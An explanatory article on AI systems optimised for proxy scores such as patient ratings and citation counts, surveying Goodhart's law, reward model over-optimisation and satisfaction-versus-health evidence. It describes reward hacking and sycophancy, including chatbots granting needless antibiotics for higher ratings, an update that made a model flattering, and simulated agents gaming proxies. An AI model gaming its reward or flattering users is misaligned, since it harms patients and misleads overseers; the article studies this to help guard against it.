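# AI systems optimised for patient satisfaction and citation counts: how the scores part from health and scientific value

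## Satisfaction scores, citation counts and the ways AI is optimised for them

AI developers use scores to improve their systems. For a medical chatbot, a convenient score is patient satisfaction, measured by the stars, survey answers or thumbs-up that patients give after a conversation. For a system that proposes scientific research, it is the citation count, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper. These scores stand in for the systems' actual purposes, which are to make patients healthier and to produce true and useful knowledge. Both are far harder to measure than a rating or a citation. Developers who optimise a score are relying on health or knowledge to improve along with it.

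If a person with a heavy cold asks a chatbot for antibiotics, the chatbot may get a five-star rating for recommending them, even though they are unlikely to help. Viruses cause the vast majority of such infections, antibiotics do nothing against viruses, and unnecessary courses cause side effects and help resistant bacteria to spread. Patients' ratings of human clinicians give some idea of how strong the incentive is. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits for colds and bronchitis, selected so that none called for an antibiotic. Patients gave five stars after 97.7% of the visits that ended with an antibiotic and 92.4% of those that ended with no prescription of any kind.

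That gap is modest, and Kambam and colleagues doubt that it means much. The company had trained its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic would not help, and 95.6% of visits that ended in a prescription for something else, such as a cough suppressant or a nasal spray, received five stars. Still, 7.6% of visits without a prescription fell short of five stars, compared with 2.3% of visits with an antibiotic. An algorithm that adjusts a chatbot over millions of conversations could detect that difference, even though a doctor with a few hundred patients might never notice it. Language models already give in to similar requests. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), 19 models granted antibiotics for sinusitis in 37.9% of 475 simulated encounters, though that figure does not show why they did so.

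A system optimised for citation counts already exists. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and year. They then used its choices to reward a second model, which takes the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. An idea earns a high reward when the first model picks it over rival ideas, meaning that it resembles work that other researchers went on to cite. Nobody runs the proposed experiment, so two ideas that look equally promising on the page earn the same reward even if one would fail in the laboratory.

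In both cases, the *underlying goal* is what the system is for, either better health or true and useful knowledge. A *proxy* is a measurable score that developers use in place of that goal. *Proxy divergence* occurs when the proxy rises while the underlying goal rises less, stays the same or falls. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise the proxy after the underlying goal has stopped improving.

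### Why the goals are hard to score

An obvious remedy would be to drop the proxy and reward health itself. The trouble is partly one of time. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 adults at a Boston clinic describe their symptoms to AMIE, a conversational system from Google, shortly before an urgent care appointment. The patients filled in a satisfaction questionnaire as soon as the chat and a short debriefing were over. To find out whether AMIE had been right about their illness, the researchers waited eight weeks and then read the medical records. (AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final one in 90% of cases.)

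A correct diagnosis doesn't ensure recovery, which also depends on the treatment, whether the patient follows it, age, other illnesses and luck. Many complaints also clear up on their own. Researchers can't credit a recovery to one conversation without a comparison group that never had the conversation, and the AMIE study had no such group.

Scientific value can take longer still. Gregor Mendel published the experiments that founded genetics in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the long horizon in their formal definition of a paper's potential impact:

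I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) is the number in its second, and E[ ] is the expected value. The sum is infinite, but in practice they cut it off after a finite number of years. One of their test questions compares two papers that appeared a week apart in July 2025, so the right answer was based on well under two years of citations. The definition equates impact with citations, so a model could satisfy it perfectly without contributing anything true.

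*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that any system pursuing a complex goal has to choose between options even though it cannot observe most abstract goals directly or foresee every consequence of an action. To choose consistently, it must place all the options on a single scale. A star rating or a citation count is an easy way to get such a scale.

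### Four routes from a score to a system

A score can shape an AI system through training on ratings, a model that predicts ratings, selection among finished answers, or a company's choice of which version to release. A Meta experiment on its Meta AI chatbot included all four. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the chatbot earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message.

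Training on ratings usually means reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Developers give a language model a prompt, the model writes responses, and each response receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The underlying goal affects training only through the reward. If polite falsehoods receive higher rewards than unwelcome truths, the algorithm makes the falsehoods more common, even if no one intended this.

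Developers normally combine several rewards, such as those for correctness and safety, and the balance between them affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers can also use ratings to tune research systems. *TIGER* (2026) describes an idea generator tuned to one researcher's ratings of candidate ideas, so the reward is based on a scientist's satisfaction instead of citations.

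Users rate very little of what they read. At Meta, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every new response, including those no user will ever see. Developers therefore train a second model, called a *reward model*, on the existing ratings. It predicts the score a new output would get, and its predictions serve as the reward. Meta's reward model estimated the probability of a heart from the recent conversation and the chatbot's reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of this method, the reward model is trained on the judgements of paid annotators.

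A reward model adds a second source of error, since it can predict the rating wrongly and the rating itself can misrepresent the patient's health. Han and colleagues' reward model gave high scores to warm, empathetic messages and to farewells, and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. That weakness may be tolerable in a companion chatbot, but telling them apart would be the most important requirement in a medical one.

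Some developers use no human raters. *Doctor-R1* (2025) presents a medical consultation model that is trained on conversations with a patient simulated by a language model. Another language model, called an *LLM judge*, scores its replies against written criteria. Whether the result tracks health or only bedside manner depends on the criteria and on how well the judge applies them. Tong and colleagues use a judge trained on citations to score research ideas in the same way.

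A score can also change what users see without anyone retraining the system. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model drafts N responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses this method. Suppose a chatbot recommends a needless antibiotic in 5% of its drafts and the reward model always scores those drafts highest. With four drafts per question, about 19% of users receive that advice. Meta used best-of-four during training, so the model also learned from the winning drafts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the point at which more selection raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. The next section covers the mathematics.

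Last, a company can optimise for a score by choosing which version of its AI to release. Before a release, developers often run an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare the scores. Meta gave at least a million prompts to each of three versions. The version optimised hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. This looks like proxy divergence in a live product, although the helpfulness score came from another reward model and so is also a proxy. Han and colleagues also suggested using predicted hearts to decide which future versions to hold back, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

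Release decisions of this kind can go wrong even when somebody has noticed a problem. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users seemed to like it in the A/B test, so the company released it anyway, then began to withdraw it within days. A company that never trained on ratings could make the same mistake. Versions of a model differ by accident as well as by design, and a company that always keeps the version users like best will also keep any flattery in it.

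### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and proxy failure

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. His point is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view at around the same time, probably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's own example was schooling, where teaching to a test makes the test a worse guide to learning and also makes the teaching worse. That second effect matters for medicine and science, because a rating that doctors or chatbots try to raise may change the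 care as well as mislead the people who read the rating.

John and colleagues group these laws and many related ones under the name *proxy failure*, their term for the process that produces proxy divergence. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. They open with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each dead rat and later for each rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but some apparently cut off the tail and let the rat live to breed, and others farmed rats for the money.

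On this account, pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, which creates pressure to raise it, and the system must be complex enough that the proxy can be raised without serving the goal. A medical chatbot meets both conditions. It can earn a better rating with an accurate and clear explanation, which helps the patient, or with an unneeded prescription, which does not. It can also help the patient in ways that do not improve its rating, such as giving blunt advice about drinking. Optimisation favours whatever raises the rating most easily, and the easy ways often bypass the goal. The agents need no intentions, so they can be a language model's candidate answers, which are only selected, as well as people such as rat catchers.

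John and colleagues predict a pressure for proxies to diverge from their goals, but that pressure can be resisted. Some proxies are so tightly bound to their goal that raising one always raises the other. Where the regulator is itself under pressure and suffers when the goal does, they expect divergence to stay smaller. They expect it to persist in institutions that face few such constraints. A company that depends on satisfied users seems to be one of these institutions, at least when the harm is a resistant infection that appears in someone else a year later. The claim that more complex systems diverge more easily is, as they acknowledge, a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, and their examples from medicine and science concern profit, patient numbers and publication metrics in human institutions.

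### Which medical systems patients can rate

Most medical AI on the market analyses images and does not talk to patients. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counts 1,039 imaging tools on the US regulator's list of authorised AI devices, nearly 80% of the total. Developers normally use diagnostic labels to train programs that look for tumours in mammograms. The model in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, for example, learned from findings marked by radiologists and the associated biopsy results.

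The labels used to train image classifiers can also be proxies. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on breast cancer detection, compares labelling mammograms by pathology with labelling them by BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious an image looks. Radiologists' grades are easier to collect in large numbers but more subjective, and a model trained on them may flag images that look suspicious to a radiologist but contain no cancer. Image classifiers still largely avoid the problem with satisfaction scores, because pleasing the patient does not improve a biopsy result.

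Conversational systems are exposed to optimisation for satisfaction scores, though developers have not necessarily trained a system on the ratings patients give it. Google built AMIE on its general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro model without any medical fine-tuning, and Brodeur and colleagues collected the patients' ratings to evaluate the system. But a clinic that builds its chatbot on a general-purpose model inherits the effects of any thumbs-up and heart emojis used to train that model, most of which came from people who were not asking about their health.

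## Why stronger optimisation separates a score from its goal

A developer has good reason to raise a chatbot's ratings if highly rated answers also tend to leave patients healthier, but that correlation describes the answers the chatbot already gives, and optimisation changes those answers. Stronger optimisation selects more answers whose scores are high by chance. It can also raise the score in ways that don't improve health, and it produces unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

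### Selecting for luck

Best-of-n sampling, in which the patient sees only the highest-scoring of n drafts, is the simplest case. A score can be high because the answer is good or because its wording happened to suit the rater, so the winning draft is probably better than average but not as good as its score suggests.

To work out how much better, assume that score and goal are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the average goal rises in a straight line with the score. Measure both in standard deviations above their averages, and let r be their correlation. A draft with score s has an expected goal of r × s, so for the best of n drafts

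expected goal = r × eₙ

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for r = 0.5. Its last column adds an invented fault in the scoring: one draft in 1,000, whatever its quality, receives a random bonus of up to 1,000 standard deviations.

| Drafts (n) | Expected score of the winner | Expected goal, normal errors | Expected goal, rare huge errors |
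|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | about 0 |

With normal errors, the score overstates the goal by more as the number of drafts grows, but the goal also keeps rising on average. It rises slowly because eₙ grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so going from 100 drafts to 10,000 adds only 0.67 to the goal. With ten drafts, about one winner in five is worse than an average draft.

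*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same result in terms of noise. If the score is the goal plus independent normal noise, the expected gain in the goal is the gain in the score multiplied by the goal's share of the score's variance. If the correlation between the score and the goal is 0.5, that share is a quarter.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal rises without limit as the score does, even if the error is not independent of the goal. But the correlation between goal and score is weaker among the highest-scoring answers. If it is 0.5 across all answers, it is only about 0.18 among the top 1% by score. A developer who checks ratings against health only in the best-rated conversations would therefore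 find little relationship, even if selecting on ratings had improved health.

In the last column of the table, there is only a 1% chance that any of ten drafts triggers the fault. With 10,000 drafts, at least one almost certainly does, so the draft with the largest bonus wins and the patient gets an answer of average quality. The fault is a crude stand-in for a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such an error is independent of the goal, and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the goal to its original average. This happens because an extreme score is much more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality and a modest error.

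Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed errors and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of a chatbot's answers would have raised its average reward by only about 0.026.

That result is puzzling because the same paper proves that optimisation can raise an unbounded goal indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, yet Gao and colleagues had seen the goal fall in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the goal. In their example, the scoring is exact for very good and very bad answers but erratic for middling ones, so strong selection ends up favouring middling answers. In a worse example, from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to occur where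 the goal is low, and pushing the score up drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier called this harmful case the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless.

### Side channels

A side channel is something that raises the score without serving the goal. Compliance with patients' requests is an obvious candidate, and an invented example shows how it can turn a useful score into a harmful one. Let q be the quality of a chatbot's care and k its compliance with requests, both measured from their averages. Suppose that

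satisfaction: S = q + 2k

health: H = q − k

Quality (q) raises both satisfaction (S) and health (H). Compliance (k) raises satisfaction twice as fast as quality does, but lowers health. If q and k vary independently across the chatbot's existing answers, with variances of 4 and 1, the covariance of S and H is 4 − 2 = 2. Their variances are 8 and 5, so their correlation is 2/√40, or about +0.32. A developer who followed up the patients would correctly find that the more satisfied ones tended to be healthier.

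The developer trains the chatbot to raise S. Suppose a unit of q is as hard to gain as a unit of k, and each training step can move only a fixed distance in the plane of q and k. S rises fastest when each step adds two units of compliance for every unit of quality. A step of length one then adds 0.45 to q and 0.89 to k, so satisfaction rises by 2.24 and health falls by 0.45.

Selecting among existing answers has the opposite effect. Showing patients the highest-scoring of ten drafts would raise expected health by 1.09, because existing answers differ more in quality (q) than in compliance (k), and the selected drafts gain twice as much q as k. The same score can therefore pass a test with best-of-N sampling and still do harm when used for training. In this example, training improves health only if a unit of compliance is more than about 1.4 times as hard to gain as a unit of quality. In practice,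 a language model can probably learn to grant requests far more easily than it can learn to diagnose better.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024, *Correlated Proxies*) saw this reversal in a simulation where they trained a few self-driving cars to improve traffic flow among human drivers, using average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the cars behind them stood still. A research system rewarded for predicted citations could similarly favour fashionable topics, if a fashionable paper is easier to produce than a sound idea.

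### Errors in the reward model

A reward model's own errors tend to grow as training takes the chatbot away from the answers on which the reward model learned. To study this, researchers need a measure of how far the chatbot has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the original model, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.4 nats for ten drafts and 8.2 for 10,000.

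Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

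best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the early gain and β is the rate at which errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it falls more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

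Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

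Normally distributed noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, as the table of drafts showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to absurdly long ones.

For a medical chatbot, the gold model in this experiment corresponds to patients' actual ratings, not their health. Even with a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly, the chatbot could still raise them by complying with patients' requests, whether or not doing so improved their health.

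Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it with a different family of models, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. It also occurs in direct alignment methods, which omit the reward model and train a language model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

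The role of training data is clearer now than it was in 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons can no longer reliably guide further optimisation. They tested how the ceiling depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score for their smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted that proxy nearly as well, so it is more certain that the ceiling rises slowly than that it follows a square root. If the square root is right, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 relevant comparisons would take trillions of comparisons.

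Developers can also collect new ratings during training and refit the reward model to the chatbot's current answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found the same diminishing gains. New ratings can correct the reward model's mistakes about what patients like, but not patients' mistakes about what is good for their health.

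### KL penalties

Apart from filtering the ratings and mixing in safety data, the standard precaution is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the original chatbot from the reward during training. The chatbot then changes its behaviour only where the predicted gain exceeds this penalty. Developers who rely on this assume that the score remains a decent guide near the original answers.

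In the invented example, that assumption holds and the penalty works. It discourages unusual behaviour, and because the original answers vary less in compliance than in quality, it discourages extra compliance more than an equal amount of extra quality. The best penalised chatbot gains two units of q for each unit of k, as under selection, and health improves. If the variance of k had been 3 instead of 1, satisfaction and health would have correlated negatively in the original answers, and penalised training would have lowered health from the start.

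Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for this. If a developer optimises S perfectly under a penalty of strength λ, the average goal G changes by

Cov(G, e^(S/λ) / E[e^(S/λ)])

with the covariance and the average E taken over the original model's answers. When λ is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the ordinary covariance between score and goal decides the outcome. When λ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the few answers with the very highest scores, and the overall correlation hardly matters. They also show that the damage from errors in the reward model grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The formula has a practical use: with health measurements for enough of the original answers, a developer could estimate the effect of training before doing any.

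In experiments, the KL penalty has done less than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. Once the model had moved a given distance, its gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In a similar experiment, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) found that a KL penalty alone could prevent over-optimisation only when it was so strong that it removed much of the improvement.

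KL divergence can also stay small when a rare harm becomes much more common. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain piece of dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and training raises that to one in 100 while changing nothing else. The divergence is about 0.04 nats, a fifth of the divergence from picking the better of two drafts. Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some trained models achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though their average quality may be no better than the original's.

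### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting points and the order of the examples. They then optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 drafts, both methods eliminated over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty eliminated the rest, at a twentieth of the strength needed when the penalty was used alone.

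That success relies on the five models making different mistakes. Coste and colleagues used random false labels, so the models had few shared errors to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences. They found that ensembles still beat single reward models, particularly when each member was pretrained separately, but that the members shared some mistakes. About 8% of the answers in their chatbot data were lists, and after training against an ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

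Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. As an ensemble grows, training on its average score approaches the result of training on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. The models' independent errors cancel at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models, but their shared errors remain. If patients consistently reward compliance, every accurate model of their ratings will reward it too, so a large ensemble would only estimate S = q + 2k very precisely.

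### Correlated proxies and a different penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that developers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as the original chatbot or current medical practice. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes scores that did not correlate with the goal to begin with, and it gives developers a clear threshold for failure. It is narrower than proxy divergence, because a chatbot that improves health slightly while its ratings rise sharply does not count as reward hacking.

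From this definition they derive a guarantee. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence, like KL, measures the distance from the base policy, but it increases much more when previously rare behaviour becomes more common. For the dangerous advice that went from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 100, χ² is about 0.98, compared with 0.33 for picking the better of two drafts. KL was larger for picking the better draft.

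Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its individual actions. The reason is clearest in their simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the true reward reflects the patient's health and the proxy puts weight on saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over time it takes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in that simulation and in a language model experiment with a gold reward model. Higher is better, and each penalty is shown at its most successful strength.

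| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −43.4 | not run |

The simulated patients got most of the possible improvement when the penalty covered situations as well as actions, and none when it covered only actions. The choice of divergence mattered much less, since a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and χ² beat KL only slightly. A chatbot that manages a patient over many conversations is closer to the insulin case.

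The guarantee weakens quickly as the correlation falls. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. At r = 0.32, the value in the invented example, the right-hand side is positive only if training achieves at least 95% of that maximum. At r = 0.9, the threshold is 44%. The developer also has to know r, which requires measuring health directly on an *audit sample*, a random selection of the base policy's consultations.

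Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in the worst case. Their method trains the policy against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five test environments, but it still depends on a good choice of r. Neither method offers any guarantee for situations that never arise under the base policy, because a correlation measured under that policy doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be elsewhere. A chatbot newly given the power to prescribe would immediately face many such situations.

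## How well patient satisfaction tracks health

Whether optimising satisfaction helps or harms patients depends partly on how closely satisfaction already tracks health. Researchers have studied this for decades in care given by humans, mostly using surveys of American patients. They usually find that better-rated care is associated with slightly better outcomes or no difference in outcomes. However, one widely cited study linked higher satisfaction to a higher risk of death, and doctors who refuse to prescribe unneeded antibiotics tend to get lower ratings.

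### What the surveys measure

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of patient satisfaction. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (Goodrich and Lazenby, 2022) reviewed 30 articles and found 22 different questionnaires and five definitions, none more recent than 2001. Findings also conflict, for example on hospital size. Larger hospitals had more satisfied patients in one American study and less satisfied patients in Norway, while a Californian study found no difference.

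Satisfaction questions ask patients to judge their care, for example with a mark out of ten, while experience questions ask whether, or how often, a particular thing happened. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands*, on patients' experience during the COVID-19 pandemic, warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because satisfaction probably reflects a patient's expectations more than the quality of the care. In *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019) give the example of two patients who have the same diagnosis and receive the same standard treatment, although one expected a different treatment. Both could truthfully report that the doctor listened and explained things clearly, yet give the doctor different marks. The same could happen with a patient who wanted antibiotics but was advised to rest.

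In the main American hospital survey, HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), patients both report facts about their care and rate it. They receive the survey between two days and six weeks after leaving hospital. They report whether they got written information about symptoms to look out for at home, rate the hospital overall, and say whether they would recommend it to friends and family. The question about written information is more obviously connected to health, since a patient who knows the warning signs can come back in time. Hays (2015), in *Are Positive Experiences with Health Care Bad for Health?*, adds that only patients can report some facts about their care, such as whether they could understand an explanation. Star ratings and thumbs-up for a chatbot record users' verdicts but none of these facts.

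HCAHPS also affects hospitals' income. In October 2012 Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, began linking part of its payments to the results. Patient experience made up 30% of a hospital's performance score in the 2014 financial year and 25% in 2018. Hung, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, cite an estimate that this put between $500,000 and $850,000 at risk for the average hospital. Scores have risen in every category since their first public release in 2008. Campbell's law would predict uncertainty about the cause, and according to Trinh and colleagues it is unclear whether patients are happier with their care or hospitals have learned to manage what the survey covers.

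Ratings also depend on who gives them. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, note that differences between patients explained more of the variation in scores than differences between clinicians in most studies of primary care visits that compared the two. One of those differences is health. In a national sample of 10,157 adults, Hung and colleagues found that people in excellent health had about six times the odds of being highly satisfied the following year as people in fair or poor health. Part of any correlation between satisfaction and health may therefore exist only because healthy people are easier to please. Medicare adjusts hospitals' scores for some of these differences, including patients' own reports of their health, but raw star ratings are not adjusted.

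### Satisfaction and the risk of death

The best-known evidence against satisfaction scores comes from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a nationally representative sample of Americans repeatedly over two years. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used data on 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor, measuring their satisfaction in the first year and their use of health care in the second. They also had death records for 36,428 of these adults, 1,396 of whom died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

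"The Cost of Satisfaction" (Fenton et al., 2012) compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness, reported health and earlier use of care. The most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, spent 8.8% more on health care in total and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, and had a 26% higher risk of death. They were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department.

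Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by granting requests for tests and treatments of little value, some of which do harm. They also considered whether very sick patients rate their doctors more highly because they rely on them more. But the most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and the excess risk of death rose to 44% when the researchers left out the sickest people.

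Despite its title, the study mostly measured patients' reports of how doctors treated them, rather than their overall opinions of their care. Four of the five questions in its satisfaction scale were about how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. Only the fifth was an overall rating. If granting requests caused the deaths, it must also have improved patients' answers about listening and respect.

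Critics soon challenged the result. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, proposed several methodological explanations for it. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, then reanalysed the same survey data. They separated deaths that good medical care can prevent ("amenable" deaths) from other deaths. They also found that more than half of patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year.

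In 2019 Jerant, Fenton and others from the original team repeated the study with 92,952 adults, counting only deaths within the two years of the survey. They added their statistical adjustments in stages. The table compares the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, and a ratio of 1 means no difference in risk. (Some of the figures are hazard ratios and some are odds ratios, but with so few deaths the two are nearly the same.)

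| Analysis | Ratio for death | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, all adjustments | 1.26 | 95% interval 1.05 to 1.53 |
| Original study, without the sickest patients | 1.44 | 95% interval 1.10 to 1.88 |
| Reanalysis, deaths that care cannot prevent | 1.26 | p = 0.03 |
| Reanalysis, deaths that care can prevent | 1.23 | p = 0.32 |
| Reanalysis, patients in the same quarter both years | 1.09 | p = 0.54 |
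| 2019 repeat, adjusted for age, sex, income and similar factors | 0.91 | 95% interval 0.73 to 1.14 |
| 2019 repeat, also adjusted for reported health | 1.57 | 95% interval 1.25 to 1.98 |

The split by type of death is weaker evidence than it looks. An association with deaths that care could not have prevented does suggest a hidden difference between the patients, such as how ill they were. But the ratio for preventable deaths is almost identical, and it may have missed statistical significance only because fewer of the deaths were preventable. Needless treatment could also cause deaths of either type.

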